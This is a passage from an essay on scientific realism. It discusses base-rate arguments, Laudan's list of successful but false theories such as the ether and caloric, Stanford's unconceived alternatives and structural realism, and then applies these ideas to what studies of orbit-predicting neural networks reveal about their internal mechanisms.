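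The calculation is correct, but the numbers are hard to get. As Dyck points out, we have to count every theory that scientists chose to test, including the forgotten ones. Scientists also discard the least promising ideas before testing, so the false theories they do test probably succeed more often than false theories in general. If those false theories succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 5, the same 20 successes imply that only about 6 per cent of the tested theories are true, and a success raises the probability that a theory is true to only about 30 per cent.

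People also disagree about which theories to count as true. *Does the miracle argument embody a base rate fallacy?* (Menke 2014) treats the no-miracles argument as a statistical inference. According to Dyck, Menke thinks the argument works for nineteenth-century optics, where the wave theory of light had several successes and its rivals had none. The philosopher Larry Laudan counts the same theory as false because it included the claim that light travels through an ether.

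Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that a field's record tells us much about a new theory. Nyström quotes Boge's comparison with weather forecasters in ancient Greece. Even if some had been fairly successful, we would not have to expect the same of a newcomer just because they also talked about the weather. Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about the newcomer, the others' record is a reasonable guide, and that anyone who expects the newcomer to do worse should say why. This is sensible, but we usually know more about a new theory, such as how closely it resembles the ones that worked.

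Boge's example from nuclear physics creates a bigger problem for realists. Physicists get correct predictions from several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another. In some, the particles inside the nucleus interact strongly, while in others they hardly interact at all. If four such models all succeed, at least three of them are false in some important respect. Nyström replies that such cases cast doubt on the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, not on the method of counting. That seems right, but the method depends on this assumption, and Dawid and Hartmann do not try to justify it. They show that we don't need a separate estimate of P(T) if we have a good estimate of P(S|not-T).

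### Why a list of false successes proves less than it seems to

Laudan drew up a well-known list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. Such a list may show only that true theories were rare. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) explains Peter Lewis's 2001 argument that inferring from the list that success is a poor sign of truth commits the same base-rate fallacy. Among the 10,000 theories, a historian would find 495 successful false theories and 95 successful true ones, even though only one false theory in twenty succeeded.

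This gives realists less than they need. Anyone who believed all 590 successful theories would have been wrong about five times out of six. For success to justify belief today, true theories must have become more common among those that scientists propose. Dyck compares this with a rare disease that mainly affects children of Scandinavian descent. A positive test is weak evidence of the disease for most people but may be strong evidence for such a child. But doctors can find out which children get the disease, whereas the claim that true theories have become more common is part of what antirealists dispute.

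Saatsi also doubts that anyone can say what belongs among the 9,405 theories that were both false and unsuccessful. They might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. If we added 10,000 worthless proposals that all failed, the rate at which false theories succeed would fall from 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, which makes success look like a better test. But 95 of the 590 successful theories would still be true, so we would have no more reason than before to believe any given one of them.

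### Predicting and fitting

A scientist can draw a straight line through any two measurements. The fit is not evidence that the real relation is a straight line, because a line would have fit whatever the relation was. P(S|T) and P(S|not-T) are both 1, so the odds do not change. A third measurement that falls on the same line is evidence, because under many other relations it would have fallen somewhere else.

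Novel predictions count for more than fitted data because a false theory is less likely to get them right, which lowers P(S|not-T). Precise predictions lower it further. Suppose a theory has a 1 in 100 chance of being true and, again, that true theories succeed 95 per cent of the time. If the theory predicts only that some quantity will rise, a false theory might be right half the time, and a success raises the probability from 1 per cent to just under 2. If it predicts a value that only one false theory in 1,000 would get right, a success raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Meyer and Auwers's successful prediction of a third form of benzildioxime was much less precise than a number to several decimal places, which may help to explain how a mistaken theory could make it.

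Magnus and Callender mention that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts the electron's magnetic moment (its strength as a tiny magnet) to better than one part in a billion. A false theory's chance of predicting it this accurately could still be higher than one in a billion, because false theories are not random guesses. Theorists usually design a new theory to agree with an older one wherever the older one worked, so even a false theory may inherit some very accurate predictions.

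Even a demanding test does not remove the need for a base rate. Suppose only one candidate theory in a million is true, and one false theory in 1,000 would pass the test. A theory that passes then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true.

### Theories that predict the same things

Let A be ordinary atomic theory and B the theory that there are no atoms but everything observable happens just as A implies. Any predictive success S is equally probable under both theories, so P(S|A) = P(S|B). Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change.

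Suppose we initially give theory A a probability of 3 per cent, theory B 1 per cent, and all other theories together 96 per cent. A and B each pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and the others 5 per cent of the time. After three successes, A has risen to about 75 per cent and B to about 25 per cent, while the others have fallen below half of 1 per cent. Further successes can't raise A above 75 per cent, because A will always be three times as probable as B.

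This is also an extreme case of successes that are not independent. At the start, if A is false, the chance of passing a test is about 6 per cent. After three successes, nearly all the remaining probability that A is false comes from B, so that chance has risen to about 94 per cent. Another success should then barely change our confidence in A.

These figures fit van Fraassen's view well. After three successes, we should be more than 99 per cent confident that A or B is true, and so that atomic theory is empirically adequate, but our preference for A over B is no stronger than before. Realists can reply that B is contrived and deserves a far lower initial probability. Someone who initially thinks A a thousand times as probable as B can end up almost certain that atoms exist. But that initial preference cannot come from the successes. Musgrave's claim that truth explains success better than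 empirical adequacy does might justify it, but Dyck doubts that realists can use explanation to justify a high enough prior in a way that most people would accept.

### Which cases count as similar

Every rate in these calculations belongs to some group of cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Norton notes in *Small-r realism* that an average American aged 20 can expect to live another 20,319 days. If such a person infers each morning that this day will not be their last, they will on average be right 20,318 times and wrong once. A doctor would not rely on this figure for a 20-year-old with advanced cancer. The patient belongs to two reference classes, 20-year-olds and people with advanced cancer, and the doctor cannot tell from the average for all 20-year-olds which one to use.

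For pipes behind walls, we can measure all the rates we need by opening the walls. Suppose a plumbing firm has records of 200 sketches for walls that builders later opened. Half the sketches were accurate, so the base rate is 50 per cent. Builders had drilled without causing a leak when following 95 of the accurate sketches and 5 of the inaccurate ones. If they follow a new sketch of the same kind and cause no leak, the firm can combine these rates and be 95 per cent confident that the sketch is accurate.

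A chemist cannot assume that the firm's 5 per cent applies to theories about molecules, because a false theory about molecules, unlike a false sketch of pipes, can be right about everything observable. Suppose one in ten false theories about molecules is like this and passes tests as often as a true one, while the rest pass 5 per cent of the time. P(S|not-T) is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14 per cent, and a success raises a prior of one half to 87 per cent instead of 95. The real proportion may be much smaller than one in ten, or larger, and opening more walls would not reveal it.

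## Successful theories that were false, and rivals nobody had conceived

Scientists have sometimes given up a theory about hidden things after it had predicted well for decades. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used such cases to argue against inferring a theory's truth from its success.

### Laudan's argument

Laudan was answering the no-miracles argument as Putnam and Boyd put it, including their claim that the central terms of mature theories refer to real things. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had explained a variety of things and made predictions that came true. The core of his argument runs:

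1. A theory is not even approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing.
2. Many past theories were successful although, as far as we can now tell, some of their central terms referred to nothing.
3. So many successful theories were not even approximately true.
4. So a theory's success does not entitle us to believe that it is approximately true.

For line 1, he points out that if nothing like genes existed, no genetic theory could be close to the truth, however well it predicted. For line 2, he lists twelve theories, including those of the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (the supposed fluid of heat), and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He guesses, without having counted, that for every successful theory whose terms refer to real things, there are half a dozen whose terms do not. If so, only about one successful theory in seven would pass even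 this minimal test.

In some of his cases, the objects the theory described did exist. Between 1920 and 1960, for example, geologists explained a great deal about mountains and rocks, but they were wrong about the mechanism because they denied that continents move sideways.

Line 4 needs more than a list, for the base-rate reasons Lewis and Saatsi gave. Later philosophers nevertheless turned the list into the "pessimistic induction", which predicts that today's successful theories will also turn out to be false. Kyle Stanford notes in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) that the challenge does not assume that today's theories are true. Successive theories of light contradict one another, so at most one is true, and a person who believed each in turn was misled most of the time, no matter which one is true.

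Realists can shorten the list. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, doubts that the theory of crystal spheres made novel predictions, which he requires for genuine success. He excludes the theory of bodily humours because medicine at the time had no settled body of background knowledge. But he concedes that the caloric and optical ether theories meet both requirements.

### The bright spot

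Fresnel treated light as waves, which reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive half a wavelength out of step. Suppose green light with a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres falls straight onto an opaque disc one millimetre in radius, with a screen a metre behind it. The centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so light bending round the edge arrives there in step and should make a bright spot. An eighth of a millimetre from the centre, the paths from the nearest and farthest points of the edge differ by about (1.125² − 0.875²)/2,000 = 0.00025 millimetres, which is half a wavelength. Light from those two points therefore cancels, so the bright spot should be tiny.

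Fresnel's theory implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a shadow. Poisson thought this absurd and expected the experiment to refute Fresnel, but the spot appeared. Laudan remarks that if this does not count as success, nothing does.

Yet Fresnel thought of the waves as vibrations of the ether, a material medium filling all space, which physicists no longer believe exists. In a reply that Egg quotes, Kitcher divides the theory's hypotheses into working posits, which its successes depend on, and idle wheels, which they don't. The successes support only the working posits. Kitcher says that Fresnel "could actually have delivered his explanations and predictions" without the ether. This seems right for the bright spot, because the calculation uses distances, a wavelength and a rule for adding waves, and the result doesn't depend on what is vibrating.

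But Fresnel thought light waves needed a medium, just as sound needs air. Half a century later James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations physicists still use for light, argued for the same view. Light takes about eight minutes to reach us from the Sun. Maxwell asked where its energy is in the meantime, and concluded that "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists". Stanford objects to Kitcher's reply because, if Maxwell misjudged which parts of the theory its success required, we may be misjudging our own theories in the same way, and we will find out only when somebody replaces them.

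I think this objection is strong, but stronger in some cases than in others. A physicist in 1820 could have written down the premises of the bright-spot calculation and seen, without knowing any later physics, that the ether was not among them. But Fresnel also worked out how much light glass reflects, and there he did reason from the ether as an elastic medium. A posit can play no part in one success and still contribute to another, so the ether's absence from the bright-spot calculation does not show that it was absent from the rest of Fresnel's successes.

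Some realists say instead that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field plays the role of carrying light. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suggests that the history of words can mislead us here, because scientists may drop a term while keeping much of the theory. He asks what we would now say if physicists had kept the words "ether" and "caloric". This is a fair warning about line 1 of Laudan's argument. But Stanford replies that reading "ether" this way preserves the word's reference by giving up the theory's account of what it referred to. If Fresnel referred to something real but was badly wrong about what it was, a realist who wants us to trust today's descriptions of electrons has gained very little.

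### Caloric

Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid that warms whatever absorbs it. Its supporters thought it could not be created or destroyed, but could lie latent in a substance. This explained why boiling water takes in a great deal of heat without getting hotter.

One of its successes concerned the speed of sound. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives about 280 metres a second for air at 0°C, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air pushes back harder, which multiplies the speed by √γ, where γ is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, so the corrected speed is 280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 metres a second, which matches the measurement.

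Laplace believed that squeezing air drove latent caloric out of it, but his calculation depends only on the true claim that rapid squeezing warms air. Psillos therefore counts caloric as idle. He adds that we do not need hindsight to say so, because scientists such as Lavoisier and Laplace already treated caloric as speculative and believed only the laws. But Stanford quotes Lavoisier as finding it hard to conceive of heat without "a real, material substance", although Lavoisier added "whatever it is". Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, also disputes Psillos's reading of the caloric theory.

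Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines is a harder case for Psillos. In 1824 Carnot argued that even a perfect engine can get only a limited amount of work from heat, and that this limit depends on the temperatures it runs between. In modern terms, an engine running between boiling water and melting ice can turn at most (373 − 273)/373, or about 27 per cent, of the heat it absorbs into work. Psillos says that Carnot relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion, not on caloric.

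Norton disagrees in *Small-r realism*. Carnot thought that heat could not be used up, so he pictured an engine as getting work from heat passing from a hot place to a cold one, much as a mill gets work from falling water. Someone who believed that heat turns into work would naturally have expected a perfect engine to convert all of it. When William Thomson later derived Carnot's limit without caloric, he had to add an independent law to replace Carnot's assumption that heat is conserved.

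Psillos could answer that Carnot's working posit was that heat passes from hot to cold, which is true, and that caloric was only his reason for assuming it. He may be right, but if realists can always give up a false assumption and keep the true claim it led to, no case from history could count against them. The speed of sound seems to me a good case for Psillos and the steam engine a bad one. *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* (Cañas 2025) argues that ordinary standards of good history are enough to help settle the dispute.

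### A test for working posits

Psillos offers a general test for whether a hypothesis is essential to a predictive success. Suppose a hypothesis H, together with other assumptions, yields a correct prediction. H is essential if the other assumptions do not yield the prediction without H, and if no other available hypothesis could take H's place. He excludes replacements contrived for the purpose.

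Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, objects that the second condition is irrelevant to credit, because whether H helped to produce a prediction depends on how scientists derived it, not on whether someone could have derived it another way. It is also unclear when a replacement has to be available. Scientists rarely look for substitutes for an assumption that is working, so the lack of one may be accidental. Lyons also criticizes Psillos for never applying the test to his own historical cases. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a new recipe with the more modest aim of identifying at least some working and idle posits in advance.

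Lyons then drops the test and asks which assumptions led scientists to their successful predictions. His main example is Kepler, who believed that planets stop unless something pushes them, and that the Sun pushes them round with rays that sweep through space. The rays could sweep round only if the Sun spun, so in a book published in 1609 Kepler predicted that it spins in the same direction as the planets travel, and in less time than any of them takes to orbit it. In 1611 and 1612 Johannes Fabricius and Galileo saw sunspots moving across the Sun's face. The Sun turns in about 25 days, while Mercury, the fastest planet, takes 88 days to orbit it.

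These were novel predictions about something nobody had observed, and they plainly depended on the false assumptions. Without the pushing rays, Kepler had no reason to think the Sun spins, so nobody can call the rays idle. A realist can fairly point out that the predictions were not very precise. The Sun could turn only one way or the other, so a false theory had a reasonable chance of getting the direction right. But this defence relies on how demanding the prediction was, and no longer on separating the posits a prediction depends on from idle ones.

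### The author's preface

Kitcher admits that we may sometimes credit a theory's success to a posit that played no part in it. He compares us to an author who is confident of each main claim in her book but says in the preface that there is bound to be a mistake somewhere. She can reasonably believe each claim and still expect some to be wrong. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, she should expect about three errors, and the chance that there are none is only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

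Egg thinks the comparison understates the charge. Antirealists claim that theorising about hidden things carries a special risk, beyond the occasional mistakes that scientists make like everyone else. Stanford makes a related complaint about the size of the errors. By current science, the wave theorists and the caloric theorists were more like an author whose main thesis is false than one who got a footnote wrong.

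Both complaints seem right to me. The preface shows how to accept a small, known rate of error. It gives no reason to think that the rate is small for theories about hidden things, or that their errors are unimportant.

### The last bottle of beer

In later work, which Egg and Norton both discuss, Stanford argues that the special risk arises when scientists support a theory by ruling out its rivals, as they often do. This method works only if the true explanation is among the ones they considered.

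Egg illustrates a safe elimination with a bottle of beer missing from the fridge. Only he and his two friends, Bob and Bill, have access to the fridge. He didn't take the beer, and Bob doesn't like beer, so Bill took it. The inference is good because Egg knows everyone who could have taken it.

Physicists reasoned similarly about light, which they took to be either a stream of particles or a wave in a medium. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which fit the wave theory and contradicted the particle theory. This seemed to leave only the wave theory. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, asked whether light was forbidden "to be anything else at all", and it turned out to be something neither side had imagined.

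How strongly ruling out one theory supports its rival depends on how much probability we set aside for theories nobody has thought of. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 45 per cent to particles, 45 per cent to waves in a medium, and 10 per cent to all unimagined theories together. An experiment then rules out particles and fits the other two options equally well. The probability of waves in a medium rises to 82 per cent (45/55). If she had instead assigned 50 per cent to unimagined theories and 25 per cent to each known theory, it would have risen only to 33 per cent (25/75).

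Stanford calls the missing possibilities unconceived alternatives. He means ordinary scientific theories that scientists would have taken seriously if anyone had thought of them, not philosophers' inventions like the theory that there are no atoms but everything happens as if there were. He argues from history that scientists in almost every field have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few well-supported theories, while later research revealed very different ones that the same evidence supported equally well. He concludes that we should expect to be in the same position.

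In 1892 August Weismann reasoned that since the cells of a body differ so much, the hereditary material controlling them must differ too, and that each cell must get only its own portion as the body grows. He called the conclusion "inevitable". In fact nearly all our cells carry the same genes, but different cells use different ones. Weismann had failed to see how cells with the same material could differ, and he had not ruled out the possibility by experiment.

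Caloric fits Stanford's pattern less well. Psillos notes that the theory that heat is motion was a rival from the start, so caloric's supporters knew of the alternative and underrated it. We can guard against that mistake by taking known rivals more seriously, which we can't do with rivals nobody has conceived.

Stanford also draws the line in a different place from van Fraassen, who separates what we can observe from what we cannot. Stanford's worry is about how we reach a belief, so it applies to some conclusions about observable things and may not apply to some about unobservable ones.

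### Looking for the neutrino

Egg uses the neutrino to show where this worry applies and where it does not. Pauli proposed the particle to account for the energy missing from beta decay. When tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, undergoes beta decay, it releases about 18,600 electronvolts of energy, but the electron it gives off carries away less than 6,000 on average.

By Kitcher's standard, the neutrino became a working posit once Fermi had built his theory of beta decay on it, because the theory required it. Egg nevertheless thinks the neutrino's status around 1950 was like that of the ether in the late nineteenth century. Physicists accepted the neutrino because their best theory seemed to need it, and they had gone wrong before by relying on that kind of reason. Someone might have explained the missing energy differently.

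To explain the paired pulses they recorded in the 1950s, Reines and Cowan had to ask what else could have set off their detector, such as cosmic rays or stray neutrons from the reactor they used as a neutrino source. They did not have to choose among general theories of matter. The pulses came more often when the reactor was running. Extra shielding that would have stopped stray neutrons did not reduce them, but replacing some of the detector's water with heavy water, which has fewer suitable protons for neutrinos to hit, did. Egg thinks this is much closer to finding out who took the beer than to deciding what light is. Physicists knew a good deal about what can trigger a detector, and they could test the possible causes one at a time.

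This is why Egg reserves belief for posits with a concrete causal role and accepts Stanford's argument about the rest. Stanford had anticipated this kind of reply. He points out that scientists also gave causal roles to phlogiston, caloric and several supposed particles of heredity, including Darwin's gemmules and Weismann's biophors, and later abandoned them all.

Egg answers that the causal roles of discarded posits were not of the right kind. Carrying away energy was also a causal role, but it was not enough to establish the neutrino. The neutrino was established because it brought about events that would not otherwise have happened. He doubts that many discarded posits ever passed this test, though he admits he has not examined them in detail.

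The test as he states it is too easy, because caloric would pass it. When a hot iron warmed a bucket of water that would otherwise have stayed cold, a follower of Lavoisier would have said that caloric from the iron had warmed it. The evidence for the neutrino was stronger, because Reines and Cowan had also checked the other possible causes. Darwin's gemmules never had such support. He supposed that every part of the body sheds them and that they collect in the reproductive organs. Galton looked for them by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, but the young were no different from usual. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood.

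A more specific version of the complaint that this no longer counts as realism starts from quantum field theory, which physicists need to say fully what a neutrino is. Egg admits that it is unclear how a quantum field can cause anything, so by his own rule he may be able to say only that something comes out of beta decay and can start the reverse process. I don't find this very troubling, because a belief this modest can last when the description of the neutrino changes. For decades physicists commonly assumed that neutrinos have no mass. Experiments around the turn of the century showed that they do, but nobody had to take back what Reines and Cowan had found.

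### Keeping the equations

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that what survives is structure. Fresnel worked out how strongly glass reflects light. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, his result is:

R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

Here I and R are the heights (amplitudes) of the incoming and reflected waves, and i and r are the angles that the rays outside and inside the glass make with a line perpendicular to its surface. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.09, so less than 1 per cent of the energy is reflected. The same equation can be derived from Maxwell's theory without assuming an ether. Worrall concludes that Fresnel's theory worked because it was right about the structure of light, even though it was wrong about light's nature.

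Worrall knew that this example was unusually tidy. More often an old equation survives only as an approximation, as Newton's formula for momentum does in relativity. Stanford adds that an equation can survive without describing anything basic. Galton, for example, held that parents contribute half of a child's hereditary material, grandparents a quarter, great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. Geneticists can still derive many of the averages he predicted, but they don't treat the series as a basic feature of heredity, because a child gets its genes from its two parents.

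The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more basic difficulty in 1928, against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. Suppose all we know about four hidden objects is that some relation puts them in a row. Any four objects can be put in a row by listing them, and the list is a relation of the required kind. So we know only that there are at least four of them. Likewise, if we know only that some relations among hidden things have a certain mathematical form, we know hardly more than how many things there are. Structural realists can reply that they mean real physical relations, such as causation, but then they claim to know more about the hidden world than its structure.

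### Case by case

Norton thinks philosophers should stop looking for the part of a theory that is sure to last. J. J. Thomson had good evidence in 1897 that electrons are charged particles. He could not have known which structure later physicists would keep, so it would have been unreasonable to tell him to believe only in the structure of his theory. Norton and Jonathan Bain did find a structure that lasted, a mathematical expression for the electron's energy, but only in hindsight.

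His own view, small-r realism, is that experience can very strongly support claims about hidden things but never make them certain. How strong the support is, and how literally to take the claims, depends on the science. For example, a kilogram of water absorbs about 2,257 kilojoules of heat when it boils into steam at 100°C. Dividing that heat by the absolute temperature, 373 kelvin, gives the increase in entropy, 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Physicists agree on this figure but still disagree about what entropy is.

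Norton is scathing about the pessimistic induction. He says its supporters pick out failures, mostly from periods when science was very different. He cites Moti Mizrahi, who drew random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws from the history of science and found that scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of the theories and 12.5 per cent of the laws. Norton doubts that we can project even these figures onto today's theories. He mainly objects that the argument leaves out the evidence we now have, so that it would be absurd, for example, to tell an astronomer to doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun because Ptolemy thought otherwise.

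That is right about the Earth, but looking at the evidence case by case does not solve Stanford's problem. People judge the strength of the evidence for a theory partly by how badly its rivals do, and they can consider only the rivals they have thought of. Maxwell knew the evidence about light as well as anyone, and according to Laudan he considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. But most of that evidence showed that light behaves like a wave, and it would have been much the same if there had been no medium. Reines and Cowan's pulses, by contrast, would have been very hard to explain without neutrinos.

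## What a neural network's behaviour shows about its mechanism

Reines and Cowan had to infer neutrinos from pulses in a detector, but researchers can read a neural network's weights and activations directly, change any of them, and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move atoms at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the weather, and researchers are in much the same position with a large network.

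Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers can record every step of training, so it is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is hidden. A network that predicts planetary orbits, for example, may have 109 million weights. Reading one weight a second, day and night, would take about three and a half years, and the list of numbers would not by itself explain how the network makes its predictions.

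### What an empiricist should say

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that matter in a network's computation, which researchers call features, are usually not single units or weights. They describe features as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", like subatomic particles.

The comparison is only partly right. Suppose a researcher proposes that a network tracks a planet's speed as 0.6 times the activation of one unit plus 0.8 times the activation of another. If the activations are 5 and 10, the feature has the value 11, which anyone can compare with the planet's speed. People can read every number in this combination, so the feature is hidden only in the sense that the researcher had to work out how to combine them.

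A neural network only does arithmetic, which a person could check on paper, even though the electric charges in a computer chip are too small to see. Van Fraassen's line between observable and unobservable things therefore gives an empiricist little reason to be agnostic about activations, or about an algorithm that correctly describes them. A theory of atoms could be right about everything observable and still be wrong about atoms, but an account of a network that is right about every activation, on every input and after every change to the weights, could be wrong about very little else.

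Nobody has checked an account of a large network that thoroughly, so the empiricist can still ask whether it holds for untried inputs. Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives also remains, because a person can read every number in the network and still miss other possible descriptions of what the numbers do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways a description can fit a neural network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 can be summed by adding them in turn, with running totals of 1, 3, 6 and so on, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both methods give 5,050, so each is a behaviourally faithful description of the other, but neither is explanatorily faithful because their intermediate numbers differ.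 A complete copy of the network would match it at every step but explain nothing, so a good explanation also has to be short enough for people to understand.

### Three inferences

Suppose a network accurately predicts where planets will be. One person concludes from its accuracy that it calculates the force of gravity. This is an inference from outputs to an internal mechanism. A second person finds an activation that rises and falls with the force and concludes that the activation represents force, which is an inference from activations to what they represent. A third works out how the network makes its predictions and concludes that real planets move in the same way. This is an inference from the model's mechanism to the world its training data came from.

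Evidence for one of these conclusions may not be evidence for the others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that researchers can often read information from a system that the system doesn't use. For example, activity in many areas of the human brain shows what category of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will classify it. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their tasks do not require.

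### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. It handles each later remark the same way, by finding a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. The judge would think the machine as intelligent as the people who wrote the conversations. Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because it only retrieves what they wrote.

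If Block is right, even perfect behaviour does not guarantee a particular mechanism. But nobody could build his machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn and spoke 20 times, the last turn alone would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, stored replies, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Like the theory that everything merely happens as if there were atoms, the machine is logically possible but gives us little reason to doubt an ordinary explanation of how a real system works. An alternative mechanism that a real network could learn would give us a stronger reason.

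### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a case. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. On solar systems left out of its training, the network's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

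The researchers then tested whether the network had acquired Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law needs only a few examples of forces to work out the rest, so Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little more training, this time on forces. They started with the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

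Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then took five samples of the network's predictions and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

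The five formulas suggest that the network did not use Newton's law when it learned to predict forces. They probably don't mean that it contains five laws of gravity, because all the predictions came from one network after the same extra training, and a formula search can return almost anything when no simple formula fits.

The test was also unfair in one respect, because the force depends on a planet's mass, which the network could not have learned from the planet's positions. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including the true force at two points from every test system, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This time the search gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which gets weaker with distance but is still not Newton's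 law.

They found something similar with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. Several networks trained on lists of moves produced a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had discs of the wrong colour on some squares but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had learned enough about the board to produce legal moves, which was its original task.

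### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so at first the lists for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. They used linear probing, which means finding the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the true coordinate. They scored the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. Vafa and colleagues' network scored 0.86, and Liu and colleagues argue that this representation of position is too rough for calculating distances, and therefore forces.

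They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with a little noise added so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

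A simple calculation suggests why. Over a short time step t, a planet's next position is approximately:

next = 2 × current − previous + t² × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the sun 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. It was last at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions therefore needs to work out the acceleration in some form to predict the next one, and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler could, without calculating any force.

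The networks that used more positions also predicted better, because noise in a few positions matters less when there are many. So Newton's force was harder to find in the networks that predicted best. For a single planet circling a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same positions, so even perfect predictions of such orbits could not show which of them a network uses.

Liu and colleagues showed that probing can read the shape of the ellipse from the network's activations, but the network may not use it. The case that the two-position network uses force is stronger, because its accurate predictions depend on the acceleration. To find out whether the other network fits ellipses, researchers would have to alter the activations that seem to encode the ellipse and see whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

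### Does the orbit case meet Kitcher's restrictions?

Kitcher would infer truth only from some kinds of success, so he could deny that the orbit network is a counterexample. The network predicts successfully, as he requires, although nobody used it to guide an intervention, such as steering a spacecraft. It also distinguishes between positions two million kilometres apart in a region 15 billion kilometres across.

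But Kitcher also requires a wide domain, and this domain is narrow. The test systems came from the same kind of simulation as the training systems, with planets that do not pull on one another. Newton's law also covers falling stones, tides, and three stars moving around each other.

The task also doesn't meet his requirement that it should not tolerate error, at least where force is concerned. It requires accurate positions, but a network could get every position right by continuing ellipses, without containing any information about force. Nothing suggests that the network's success depended on errors that cancel out, though it is hard to be sure without knowing its intermediate steps.

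The inference from success to truth survives this case, because two of its conditions were not met. But the case also makes the inference less useful. Whether a task tolerates error depends on which claim we are considering. Accurate orbits are good evidence that the network has captured the shape of orbits in some way, but very weak evidence that it has captured the force. We can tell the difference only because we already know that ellipses predict orbits accurately without any forces. When a network is trained on something less well understood than planets, there may be a similar alternative that nobody has thought of.

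### From the network to the planets

Even if we fully understood the orbit network, we would not know from that alone how planets move. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model at first provides only hypotheses about the world, which researchers then have to test by other means, such as new measurements or experiments.

For example, an astronomer who found ellipses in the network trained on simulated planets and concluded that real planets follow perfect ellipses would be wrong. Real planets pull on each other, and astronomers found Neptune through its pull on Uranus. The simulation left these pulls out, so studying the network could not have revealed them. A network trained on real observations could also mislead, by making good predictions with a method that has no counterpart in nature, such as fitting a curve to a planet's last hundred positions.

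### Two networks that draw the same skull

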